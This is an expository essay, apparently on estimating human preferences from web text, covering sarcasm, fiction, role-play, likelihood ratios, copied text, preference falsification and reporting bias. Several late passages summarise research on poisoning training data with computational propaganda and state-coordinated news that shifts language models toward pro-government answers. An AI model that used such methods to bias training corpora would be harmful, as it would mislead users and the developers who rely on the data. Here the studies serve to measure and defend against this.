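A parody has to resemble what it mocks, and readers usually recognise it because it goes further than any sincere person would. If some sincere people do go that far, the same words could come from either kind of author. A post that reads "Anyone who drives into town should lose their licence for life" might have been written by a cycling campaigner or by someone mocking cycling campaigners. Readers could find out which by looking at the author's other posts, but a scraper may have kept only this one.

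People sometimes label their sarcasm, and readers can miss it when the label is removed. For an older dataset, researchers collected tweets marked with tags such as "#sarcasm", removed the tags, and gave the tweets to annotators. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) retrieved 831 of these tweets and found that the annotators had labelled 486 of them (58%) as not sarcastic. Some of those labels may be right, since a person can write "#sarcasm annoys me!" and mean it. But many people presumably added the tag because they thought readers would need it.

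Programs can do better when the parody imitates a particular person. *Analyzing Political Parody in Social Media* (2020) describes programs that learned to separate politicians' tweets from those of accounts parodying them. The best was right about 90% of the time on accounts that had not appeared in the training data. This is easier than Poe's problem of telling a parody of a fanatic from a real fanatic, because few politicians tweet like the accounts that parody them.

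### What authors meant and what readers saw

Most collections of sarcasm rely on tags or readers' judgment. Oprea and Magdy instead asked Twitter users to label their own tweets. Each user submitted one sarcastic and three ordinary tweets they had already posted, explained why the first was sarcastic, and rewrote it to convey the same meaning without sarcasm. After checks by a linguist, the collection held 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others. In one sarcastic tweet, the author appears to claim that a video is fake, just like the moon landings, but in the plain version accepts both as real.

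*iSarcasm* uses tweets that carried no sarcasm tag. For 459 of them, it compares the tweet writer's own label with the majority verdict of three outside readers.

| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| **Author meant it as sarcasm** | 61 | 26 |
| **Author did not** | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. They didn't agree with one another very well either, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.39. Their total count was more accurate than their labels for individual tweets because the two kinds of error partly cancelled. They counted 111 sarcastic tweets, and the true number was 87.

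Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, found a smaller gap between how much sarcasm writers reported and how much readers saw. They asked 188 people to reply to imagined situations, such as a friend's odd birthday present, and then rate how sarcastic their own replies were. Other people rated the same replies with the situations in view. The writers rated 31% of the replies as sarcastic, and the readers 34%. Readers may therefore be better at estimating how much sarcasm a collection contains than at identifying which remarks are sarcastic, at least when they can see what prompted each remark. The situations provoked an unusual amount of sarcasm, as earlier studies put the normal share at 8% to 12%.

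Treating a sarcastic passage as an endorsement of the opposite view often works, but it can fail when the writer is overstating or understating a view they hold. The linguist who sorted the 777 sarcastic tweets classed 64 as overstatements and 12 as understatements. For example, a cyclist who has just escaped from under a lorry may write "Ban every vehicle on Earth". She doesn't mean it literally, but reversing it would wrongly suggest that she supports lorries.

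### How well programs detect sarcasm

Researchers usually score sarcasm detection with an F-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are sarcastic) and recall (the share of sarcastic texts that are flagged), with 1 as a perfect score. Oprea and Magdy's outside readers scored 0.616 against labels from the tweets' writers. Seven programs that had scored up to 0.874 on older collections did worse, and the best of them scored 0.364. It found 79% of the sarcastic tweets but flagged more than three times as many tweets as were sarcastic.

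Large language models made the same kind of error. *SarcasmBench* (2024) tested several on a successor to the iSarcasm collection, in which people had also labelled their own tweets. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.398 without examples and 0.523 with two. With two examples, it found 89.5% of the sarcastic tweets, but only 37% of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic. Llama 3 8B, tested without examples, labelled almost every tweet sarcastic and so found all the sarcastic ones. A researcher who used either model to remove sarcasm before counting endorsements would also discard many sincere endorsements.

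Scores from this year are higher, but they measure something different. In *RAM-SD*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o detects sarcasm in online arguments, tweets and television dialogue. On its own, the model averaged 68.7% accuracy. They then built a system that finds similar sarcastic and sincere examples, chooses a plan of analysis, has several copies of GPT-4o examine the text from different angles, and uses a final copy to classify it. This raised average accuracy to 77.7%, although accuracy on the television dialogue was only 69.4%. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step, without this system, lowered its average to 59.4%.

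None of those four collections uses authors' own labels, so the scores mostly measure agreement with readers, which appears to be easier to achieve than agreement with authors. Jang and Frassinelli trained programs on both kinds of label and found that those trained on readers' labels consistently did better on held-out texts of the same kind. Most of the programs also did badly on a collection they had not been trained on, partly because sarcasm between friends differs so much from sarcasm in a political argument.

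GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models will probably do better, but no model can recover an intention if the text it is given contains no sign of it. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* warns that making models larger does not guarantee that they understand sarcasm, and *Commander-GPT* (2025) reports that small models trained for the task still beat large general ones on posts that combine words and pictures.

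### Fiction as pretended assertion

A novelist pretends more openly than an ironist. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) compared a newspaper report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a lieutenant potters in a Dublin garden in 1916. Both writers use their words literally. But the reporter makes an assertion, which commits her to its truth, to having evidence for it, and to believing it. Murdoch makes no such commitments, so she hasn't made a mistake or lied if the lieutenant never existed.

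Searle argues that Murdoch is pretending to assert. She does write the sentences, just as a child pretending to drive a parked car does turn the steering wheel, but a shared convention suspends the commitments that the sentences would normally bring. Writer and reader both know the convention, so the pretence deceives nobody. Bergman and Franzén (2022), in *The force of fictional discourse*, describe a rival view that fiction is an instruction to imagine something. The choice between these accounts hardly matters for counting views, because the novelist doesn't assert what the sentences say under either one.

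Searle also argues that a text is fiction because its author intended it to be, not because of anything in its wording or meaning. A page from the middle of a realistic novel could pass for a memoir, so a corpus that omits the title page lacks the best evidence of which it is.

Searle also argues that a work of fiction usually commits its author to some claims about the real world. He identifies them by asking what would count as a mistake. If Sherlock Holmes takes an impossible route to Paddington Station, Conan Doyle has made a mistake, because the London of the stories is meant to be the real one. Searle reads the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, on happy and unhappy families, as Tolstoy's own assertion.

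For values, the corresponding question is whether a reader who disagrees can fairly complain to the author. When Ines says at dinner that cars should be banned from the city centre, a motorist who disagrees can't fairly complain to the novelist. He would have better grounds if the novel portrayed every driver as a drunk.

### Character, narrator, implied author and author

The last example depends on the whole book rather than any sentence in it. In 1961 the critic Wayne Booth introduced the term "implied author" for the person whose values readers infer from a work as a whole. The implied author can differ from the narrator, who tells the story, and from the real author, who may have written it for money. The chain for a line of dialogue can therefore have four links: ⟨author, implied author, narrator, character⟩. Searle points out that in a first-person story the writer goes further and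 pretends to be someone else making assertions, as Conan Doyle pretends to be Dr Watson.

Here are three invented novels that deal with the view "Cars should be banned from the city centre".

| Novel | Character | Narrator | Implied author | Real author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer tells the council to ban cars. He hopes to ruin the shops and buy them cheaply. | For, in public | Neutral | Against the developer, unclear on the ban | Unknown |
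| A man who neglected his family tells his own story and blames the traffic for driving them away. | The narrator is the main character | For | Doubts the narrator, unclear on the ban | Unknown |
| A van kills a child on Market Square. The council does nothing, and a second child dies. Nobody mentions a ban. | No stance stated | No stance stated | For | Probably for |

A simple program that treats a villain's opinions as views the author rejects could sometimes be wrong, because villains also hold plenty of ordinary opinions, and novelists often give them good arguments to avoid making them stupid and dull. The developer's scheme shows that the author expects readers to dislike swindlers, but the ban he proposed could still be a good idea in that city.

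A novel with an unreliable narrator may contain hundreds of first-person sentences against cars that seem sincere. Readers learn to doubt the narrator from details he lets slip, such as a birthday he forgot. A program that reads one page at a time will take him for a campaigner. Jonathan Swift used the same device for satire in *A Modest Proposal* (1729), where a calm narrator recommends that the poor sell their babies as food.

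The third novel, written to persuade, makes the strongest case for a ban, although a search for that view would not find it. Searle says that almost any important work of fiction conveys a "message" that is not in the text, and that nobody has a general theory of how this works. A real novel can be even harder to count, because its characters may also argue the other side. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* against slavery and filled it with people who defend or excuse it.

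An annotator who has only a passage from a novel can usually label the character's stance. The author's stance should be labelled "unknown" unless the passage is commentary from outside the story, like Tolstoy's opening, though some readers would attribute even that sentence to the narrator. An annotator with the whole book could add one label for the implied author's stance, applied to the book as a whole rather than to any passage.

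### The case for learning values from stories

Some researchers think this caution overlooks the best evidence in fiction. A story describes what people do and what happens to them afterwards, including who is grateful and who is angry. We can learn from that without knowing what the novelist believes.

Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, hypothesise that a program that understands stories could learn the values "tacitly held by the culture from which the stories originate". Georgia Tech's announcement of the same title (2016) presents their system, Quixote, as a substitute for the user manual that humans lack. The standard example is a robot that must fetch a prescription quickly. Robbing the pharmacy would be fastest, so the robot needs a reason to wait in line.

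According to Innovation Toronto's article of the same name, an earlier system called Scheherazade collects story plots from people over the internet and combines them into a plot graph, which records the normal order of events. Quixote then uses the graph to train an agent by trial and error, rewarding it for behaving like the protagonist and punishing it for behaving like the antagonist or at random. Riedl and Harrison call the work preliminary and report that the rewards prevented "psychotic-appearing behavior".

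Later studies used published stories. *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, shows two boys in the same everyday situation, where Gallant behaves well and Goofus badly. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) labelled everything Gallant does as acceptable and everything Goofus does as unacceptable, and trained several models to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart. It replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that the models could not simply learn which name went with good behaviour.

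Crowdworkers for *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022) added labels for the social principle that each act follows or breaks. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) uses both sets of labels and trains models on the pictures as well as the words.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued more broadly, in talks and in print, that the written record is a huge source of evidence about human preferences because so much of it describes people doing things and other people getting upset about them. This applies to court reports and letters as much as to novels.

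The argument is strong for values that nearly everyone shares. A murder mystery satisfies readers only if they want somebody to catch the murderer. Thousands of such plots are evidence of what writers expected their readers to feel, and writers who guess wrong tend to sell few books. Fiction can also show values that people rarely state, because the characters react to a violation without explaining why it was wrong.

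### Objections from genre, the market and shock

Rewards and punishments in a story depend heavily on its genre. In a heist film, the protagonist robs the pharmacy and may well get away with it. An agent rewarded for imitating him would learn the behaviour that Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, was supposed to prevent. Quixote avoids this problem because its plots describe how an errand normally goes.

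Readers of *Goofus & Gallant* can tell which behaviour the strip endorses because Gallant is always right and Goofus always wrong. Few other stories mark this so clearly. The strip is also meant to instruct, so it is evidence of what adults want children to learn, which isn't always what the adults do or would choose for themselves. *Learning Norms from Stories* acknowledges that stories suitable for teaching norms are difficult to collect, because writers often assume that readers already know the norms.

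A second objection is that stories have to sell. People enjoy reading about murder and revenge without wanting more of either in their own town. Publishers choose manuscripts partly for what people enjoy reading, so the books in a shop are much more direct evidence of what people like to read than of how they want to live. If a hundred thrillers end with the hero shooting the kidnapper, readers evidently like that ending, but many of them would still want the police to arrest a real kidnapper.

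Some writers also set out to disturb readers. A horror story in which the cruellest character inherits the house may shock readers because they think cruelty should not be rewarded. A moral fable based on the same norm would end with that character in prison. A program therefore cannot infer the norm from the ending alone. It would also need information about how the writer expected readers to react, which is close to what the program was meant to learn.

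Bystanders' reactions in a story are probably better evidence of what people prefer than the ending is, because even a shocking story needs ordinary people who are shocked. But these reactions mostly reveal values that few people dispute. A novel in which neighbours shun a reckless driver is evidence that people resent reckless driving, though it reveals very little about whether they would vote for a car ban or most other contested policies.

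### Role-played text

In role-play, unlike in most fiction, the player speaks as someone else, often in the first person and with no narrator to mark the change. The player may then state their own views a line later.

In games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, it can be hard to tell whether a player is speaking in character. One player describes the world and speaks for everyone else in it, while the others each play a character. A player may say "I burn down the mill" in character and then ask if anyone wants more crisps. Researchers have collected transcripts from *Critical Role*, a programme in which voice actors play the game, with each line labelled with the actor's name. An innkeeper's opinion of the king therefore appears under the name of the actor who voiced him. Software that analyses a novel has to work out which character is speaking, whereas with these transcripts it has to work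 out whether a named actor is speaking in character.

Persona writing poses the same problem, with fewer clues that the views may not be the writer's own. For Persona-Chat, a 2018 collection of conversations, researchers gave paid participants short invented profiles and asked them to chat as if the profiles were their own. A participant who says she loves skiing may never have skied. Developers now have language models write in the voices of invented people too. In Goffman's terms, such text may have no principal, because nobody holds the position the words establish. If it reaches the web without a label, it will look like thousands of people giving their opinions.

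The organisers of a debating competition decide in advance how many teams argue each side. If they assign half the teams to each side of a debate on banning cars, about half the speeches will favour a ban, whether all the speakers would vote for one or none would. The speeches do show which motions the organisers thought worth debating and which arguments the speakers expected to persuade the judges. Lawyers' closing speeches are similar, except that clients choose the side. Debaters and lawyers never have to reveal their own views, unlike an essayist who plays devil's advocate.

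Readers can misjudge a writer's views even when they know the writer was assigned a side. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Students who were told that the writers had no choice of side still judged those who wrote pro-Castro essays to be more favourable to Castro than those who wrote anti-Castro essays. Annotators who know that a debater was assigned a side may well make the same mistake.

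### How much of a corpus is fiction

Published figures give only a rough idea of how much training text is fiction. Three of the Pile's listed sources consist of books: Books3 (about 12% of the text), Project Gutenberg (about 2%) and a set of self-published books (under 1%). Film and television subtitles add another 1.5%. Fiction from these sources therefore makes up at most about 16% of the Pile, and probably a good deal less, since Books3 and Project Gutenberg also contain histories, biographies and cookery books.

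Such lists don't show how much fiction is in the ordinary web pages that make up most other corpora. When linguists had people classify a large sample of English web pages for the Corpus of Online Registers of English, they found that short stories were a very small part of it. But a small share of a very large corpus is still a lot of text, and it isn't spread evenly across views. Views about bus fares rarely appear in fiction, while a view such as "Machines should rule over people" may appear in stories more often than anywhere else. The overall share of fiction is therefore a poor guide to how much of the text expressing a particular view is fiction.

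Once software has identified a text as a novel, it can work out quite reliably who is speaking. The system that Michel and colleagues tested would credit only about 5.5% of quotations to the wrong character.

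## How strongly each kind of text bears on what people prefer

Even if a program always identified the speaker correctly and we could sort text into endorsements, reports, rebuttals and stories, we would still have to judge how far each passage should change our minds. Keeping only the endorsements would discard the local paper's report that six in ten survey respondents want the car ban, which is better evidence about the city than the Bridge Street blog. It would also treat every endorsement as equally trustworthy.

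### The likelihood ratio

The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a passage is under two hypotheses. If the question is whether the author holds a view, the ratio is:

likelihood ratio = P(passage, if the author holds the view) ÷ P(passage, if the author does not)

P stands for probability. A ratio above 1 makes it more likely that the author holds the view, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. To use it, we take the odds before reading the passage and multiply:

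odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

Suppose 30% of a city's residents want cars banned from the centre. If we know nothing else about a resident, the odds that they want the ban are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The table gives invented figures for how many residents write each kind of passage in a year.

| Passage | Per 1,000 residents who want a ban | Per 1,000 who don't | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the author wants a ban (30% before reading) |
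|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 40 | 2 | 20 | 90% |
| Neutral report | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 34% |
| Rebuttal | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 2% |

For the endorsement, 0.43 × 20 gives odds of about 8.6 to 1, or a probability of about 90%. The neutral report has a ratio slightly above 1 because people who want a ban may be a little keener to write about it. The school debate speech should have a ratio of exactly 1 because the club drew lots for the sides.

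The rebuttal is as informative as the endorsement, because it divides the odds by 20 while the endorsement multiplies them by 20. But the endorsement share counts the rebuttal the same as the neutral report.

The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. If only 1% of residents held a view, an endorsement with the same ratio of 20 would raise the probability that its author holds the view to 17%. In a city of 100,000, the 1,000 people who hold the view would write 40 endorsements, and the 99,000 who don't would write 198. Most apparent endorsements of a very rare view could therefore come from jokers, paid writers and people who enjoy an argument.

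Real ratios would be hard but possible to find. Researchers could collect posts and then privately ask the writers what they think, much as Oprea and Magdy did for sarcasm.

### One rebuttal, two conclusions

Each ratio applies to a particular hypothesis, and the same passage can make one hypothesis less likely and another more likely. Suppose the local paper prints a letter arguing that dogs should not be banned from the city centre. Before reading it, we thought there was a 1% chance that its author wanted such a ban and a 20% chance that anyone in town did. The letter lowers the first probability and raises the second.

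With the table's ratio of 0.05, the chance that the author wants dogs banned falls from 1% to about 1 in 2,000. Such a letter might have a 10% chance of appearing if somebody in town wants the ban, and a 1% chance if nobody does, because people occasionally argue with an imaginary opponent. The ratio would then be 10, and the chance that somebody wants dogs banned would rise from 20% to 71%.

A rebuttal is useful evidence that somebody holds the view it rebuts only if there was real doubt that anybody did. Most people already know that somebody wants to ban cars, so another letter opposing a ban provides almost no further evidence of that.

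### Why copies add so little

To learn what a city's residents want, rather than what one author wants, we can compare two hypotheses, for example that 60% of residents want a car ban and that 20% do. If we pick a resident at random and she honestly says yes, her answer is 60 ÷ 20, or 3, times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. If we pick five residents independently and all of them honestly say yes, their answers are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243, times as likely under the first, which is very strong evidence for it over the second.

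Multiplying like this is correct only if each answer tells us something that the others didn't. The general rule for two passages is:

combined ratio = ratio for the first × [P(second, given the first, if H is true) ÷ P(second, given the first, if H is false)]

H is the hypothesis. When one paper prints Maria Holt's remark about banning cars and a news site's software reprints it, the reprint was equally likely whatever the city thinks, so the factor in brackets is 1. If all 3,200 copies and reposts had been automatic, they and the original remark would together still have a ratio of about 3. Treating them all as independent would give 3 to the power of 3,201, a number with more than 1,500 digits. Reposts by people who chose to share the remark add some evidence, but less than the same number of people speaking up separately.

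Gordon and Van Durme (2013) describe in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* an evaluation of Knext, a program that extracted general claims from large collections of text. Judges found claims more acceptable if Knext had extracted them at least twice rather than once, but further repetition made almost no difference. Gordon and Van Durme suggest giving more weight to claims that appear in distinct wordings, because some text, such as song lyrics, is repeated many times on the web.

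Copying between news outlets is harder to recognise because journalists may pick up a quotation without saying where they saw it. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* estimates how often one outlet's use of a quotation causes another to use it. For Russian state-controlled media, the average effect on other Russian outlets was 24.2%, meaning that when another outlet used a quotation after the state media had, the state media was the cause roughly a quarter of the time. The figure was 24.7% for Radio Echo Moscow, which the study uses as an example of an independent outlet that is still affected. A quotation's appearance in ten such outlets is therefore weaker evidence than ten separate decisions to print it, though stronger than ten copies.

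### Endorsements under social pressure

An endorsement is the strongest evidence in the table because so few opponents of the ban write one. If the number who do rises from 2 per 1,000 to 10, the ratio falls from 20 to 4, and the probability that the author wants a ban falls from 90% to 63%. Several things can raise that number, including the wish to fit in.

The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines a private preference as what someone would express without social pressure, and falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from it. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used the idea to explain revolutions that almost nobody had expected. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a small event that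 makes the opposition look stronger can lead many of them to stop hiding it at the same time. Texts collected a month before such a revolution would have contained many endorsements of the government.

In *Living a Lie*, Duffy and Lafky (2018) tested a similar idea with a laboratory game that gave players reasons both to be honest and to conform. Players could keep publicly supporting the old position after most of them had privately come to prefer the new one, because they didn't know they were now the majority.

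The best measurement of the effect on opinions that look sincere is probably an experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, asked students how much they agreed with statements on subjects such as reparations for slavery and the removal of Confederate statues. He promised some of them anonymity and hinted to the others that fellow students might see their answers and names. The second group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to what students considered acceptable on campus, a modest shift.

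The loss of information was larger. Braghieri found that the public answers revealed 25% to 50% less about the students' backgrounds and about choices they made with real incentives. He measured this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing tells us about another. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, gives 30% to 50% for the later published version, which added a second campus.

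A distorted statement can still be fully informative. If every student added two points to their agreement on a ten-point scale, a reader who knew this could subtract two. But Braghieri found that moderates and conservatives changed their answers more than liberals did, so an 8 might be a liberal's honest 8 or a conservative's inflated 6, and no single correction works for both. Readers also tend not to correct for the distortion. According to Orlando, students took their peers' public statements as authentic unless someone pointed out the effect of social image. People who label endorsements in a corpus may well take them at face value too.

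Econlib also mentions confidential interviews with 1,452 students at two American universities, 88% of whom said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because the interviewers asked whether students had ever done this, so even a single minor instance counted as a yes.

Social pressure makes endorsements of the approved view weaker evidence of what people prefer, and endorsements of the disapproved view stronger but rarer. If most people on a street want the car ban and are unpleasant to anyone who doesn't, a neighbour who writes that cars should stay has little reason to pretend. It is uncertain how much of this applies to the web. Many people write there under false names, which ought to make honesty easier, and most topics are less sensitive than the ones Braghieri chose.

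### Text from governments, companies and programs

Some writers are paid or ordered to endorse a view, and some endorsements have no human author. The likelihood ratio for such a passage can be close to 1, because it would have appeared whatever the writer or the public thought.

State-directed text is the best documented kind. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for Chinese documents that shared five-word sequences with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions.

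The second percentage matters more here. Someone estimating what Chinese speakers think of a political leader would have to account for state media, since up to a quarter of the relevant documents might repeat official wording, whereas someone estimating what they think of noodles could ignore it. A match doesn't prove that a document is propaganda, because a critic might quote an official speech at length, or a citizen might repost it out of conviction. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts "until it looks like part of the broader information environment".

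Waight and colleagues also further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model, on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. So a model can acquire a preference from text that is hardly any evidence of what people prefer. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for Good Authority, the researchers warn that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones do, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect the same text would have in ordinary training. Across 37 countries, they also found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom, but this is only a correlation.

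They add that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models. Others suspect the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin web domains run from Moscow, of trying to do this. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), citing earlier investigations, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Whatever their motive, these articles inflate any count of the views expressed in text.

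Automated comments are another possible source. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated such comments without posting any on real sites and followed them through the steps that turn web pages into a training corpus. They estimate that somebody commenting wherever possible could reach about 0.13% of documents. Wikipedia, by comparison, makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate depends on one set of filters and ignores defences that sites may have against automated posting. It also covers only what an attacker could reach, so it doesn't show how many documents already contain such comments.

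Paid text varies more. Graf and colleagues found that the wording of automatically placed advertisements doesn't reach the corpus, because the usual crawlers save a page before the advertisements load. A sponsored article or paid review probably would, because it is ordinary text. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that included small amounts of invented praise for one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The models came to favour the brand, but the larger ones lost most of that preference after further training on example conversations.

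Paid text is still some evidence of what the payer prefers. A company that pays for a hundred blog posts in favour of a car ban has shown that it wants the ban, or at least expects to profit from it, but the posts don't show that a hundred bloggers hold that view.

### A few people write most of it

Honest endorsements can also mislead when they come from a small and unusual group. The Pew Research Center reported in 2019 that the most active 10% of adult Twitter users in the United States wrote 80% of all tweets by US adults. On average, a user in that group wrote 36 times as many tweets as a user outside it.

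Suppose that, among a city's residents who post, the most active 10% write 80% of the posts, and that half of this group want a car ban but only a fifth of the other posters do. People who want the ban then make up 23% of the residents who post, but they write 44% of the posts. This gap arises even though nobody has lied and every endorsement may be excellent evidence about its author. Both figures also leave out residents who never post.

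The remedy is to count people rather than passages. A second post by the same person in favour of the ban is further evidence that she wants it, but almost no evidence about anyone else. However, the software that extracts a page's text for a training corpus often drops the author's name, so a researcher may be unable to tell forty posts by one person from one post each by forty people.

### What everyone accepts and few people say

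Falsified, paid and repeated endorsements all make a view look more popular than it is. Widely shared preferences have the opposite problem. The number of sincere endorsements we should expect is roughly:

endorsements = people × share who hold the view × share of those who say so

In the table's invented example, 30% of a city's 100,000 residents want the car ban, and 4% of those people write in favour of it, which produces 1,200 endorsements a year. Nearly all residents think that drivers should not run pedestrians over, but if one in 10,000 of them writes it down, that view gets about 10 endorsements. Counting endorsements would make the car ban look 120 times as popular as a view that nearly everyone shares.

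Reporting bias is Gordon and Van Durme's term for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In a collection of about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time". They explain the gap partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. Everybody knows that people breathe, so writers seldom have a reason to mention it. Writers also favour topics that interest their readers, such as murder.

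Their evidence concerns events and body parts rather than values, but the same reasoning should apply to preferences. If so, a lack of endorsements is poor evidence that people reject a view. The ratio for silence is close to 1 for views everybody accepts and for views nobody has thought of.

One partial remedy, recommended by Gordon and Van Durme, is to look at what writers take for granted. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" shows that the writer expected a crash to hurt people. Sentences can reveal preferences in the same way. Someone who writes "The bus was late, but at least I got a seat" assumes that people like to be on time and would rather sit than stand. Words such as "luckily", "unfortunately" and "at least" could help a researcher find such sentences.

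People also mention unsurprising things that they value, so what writers choose to report is a further clue. Gordon and Van Durme observe that reports of a forest fire cover the homes destroyed and the people killed or injured, while few readers care how many chipmunks died. Even a neutral news report can therefore be evidence of what its readers care about. None of this removes the bias entirely, since "plane that crashed" is still more common than "plane that landed" in the same kinds of construction.

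Training a model on the text doesn't remove reporting bias. Shwartz and Choi's *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* found that early pretrained models were better than their training text at judging the plausibility of common but unspoken things, but tended to overestimate the plausibility of very rare ones.

### What people say and what they do

Some economists would object that this gives too much attention to words. They prefer to infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Someone who sells their car gives up more than someone who only writes that they would love to live without one. Surveys that ask how much people would pay for a park or a cleaner river support the objection. In a 2005 review of 28 studies that compared such answers with real payments, James Murphy and colleagues found that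 the median hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one.

Defenders of stated preference reply that choices depend on the options available. A nurse whose shift ends after the last bus drives to work, but she may still want the centre closed to cars. No resident can choose a car-free centre alone, so nobody's daily behaviour shows whether they would like one. People also regret some of their choices, as most smokers who have tried to stop regret smoking.

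Defenders of revealed preference can answer that some behaviour does bear on shared goods. If buyers pay more for otherwise similar houses on quiet streets, they evidently value the quiet. But house prices mostly show the preferences of people who can afford houses, and wanting quiet outside your own window isn't the same as thinking the council should ban cars. People can also falsify their behaviour. In the kind of country Kuran describes, someone who hides a dislike of the government in conversation will probably also attend its parades.

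Statements and choices overlap as evidence more than the dispute suggests. Braghieri's students made some choices with real incentives, and their private answers predicted those choices better than their public answers did. So what people say is related to what they do, but less closely when others are listening. A corpus also contains many reports of choices. "I sold the car in March" is still only a statement, but it is more specific than "I'd love to live without a car", and neighbours could catch the author lying, so it should usually have a higher likelihood ratio for a preference about how to travel.

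I would give people's statements, especially private ones, more weight than their choices as evidence of what they think a city should do, because statements can address the policy itself. I would trust their choices first when the question is what they want to buy, eat or watch.

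## Labelling stance, source and mode step by step

To decide how much weight a passage deserves, we have to know who speaks in it, how it presents the view, and which speakers accept it. Stance-aware measurement is any method that labels who takes which stance before counting anything. A complete version has six steps, but most published projects carry out only some of them.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
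|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieve | A view and a corpus | Text that may contain the view |
| 2. Choose the unit | The retrieved text | Sentences, passages or whole documents to label |
| 3. Find the sources | One unit | Its source chain, starting with the author |
| 4. Label the mode | The unit, its source chain and anything known about where it appeared | Endorsed, reported, quoted, rebutted, mocked, fictional, role-played or other |
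| 5. Label the stances | The view and each source | For, against, neutral, unclear or unknown, once per source |
| 6. Aggregate | All the labels | Counts by stance, mode and source |

Errors in one step carry into the next. Nobody can label a passage that the search missed, and a labeller who credits a quotation to the wrong person will often get that person's stance wrong too.

### Retrieving passages

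Keyword searches miss paraphrases, which can be very common. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes a competition for programs that detect stance in tweets. About 65% of the tweets on legalising abortion contained none of the terms "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice", and about 30% of those on Hillary Clinton contained neither "Hillary" nor "Clinton". An ordinary search would probably miss a smaller share, because the researchers had found the tweets through hashtags such as "#HillNo" and then deleted those hashtags.

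Search terms can also favour one side. A search for "car-free" will mostly find supporters of the idea, while "war on motorists" will mostly find opponents. For each target, Mohammad and colleagues took equal numbers of tweets with supportive, hostile and ambiguous hashtags. This gave programs enough examples of each stance to learn from, but the share of supporters in the collection therefore doesn't measure support among Twitter users in general.

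A language model can search more broadly than a list of words. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to go through a million random web pages and keep any that were even remotely connected to one of five kinds of harm, which left about 50,000 for closer study. In a trial of the prompt on about 200 relevant pages, the model missed none. But the researchers had found those pages by typing the topics into search engines, so the pages were probably easier to recognise than ones that touch on a topic in passing.

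### Choosing how much text to label

Single sentences are the easiest units to handle, but a reported view will look like the journalist's own if the sentence is read without the "critics say" that came before it.

Labelling whole documents causes the opposite problem, because one label has to cover several people's views. An article might quote a baker who wants the ban, a driver who opposes it and a councillor who hasn't decided. The label "neutral" would be right for the journalist and the councillor but wrong for the baker and the driver.

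Splitting a document and then combining the results doesn't necessarily help. To test Google's Perspective on long pages, Mendu and colleagues cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and gave the page the score of its worst piece. This makes sense for finding pages that contain any harmful text, but if the same method were used to label an author's views, one quoted insult could decide the label of a long report.

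A reasonable compromise is to label each passage separately but show the labeller the whole document, including its title. The benefit of extra context will vary. Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier whose F-score rose only from 0.83 to 0.85 when it could read 1,024 tokens of a page instead of 512.

### Finding out who believes what

*Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection* (Gupta, Blodgett and colleagues, 2022) is the most complete published attempt to label every source. Its program takes one sentence at a time and finds the possible sources, always including the author. It then finds the events or claims and labels each source's commitment to each one. In one example, an author quotes a magazine's speculation about what Mitch McConnell said about Barack Obama. The sentence has four sources and three events, so it gets twelve labels.

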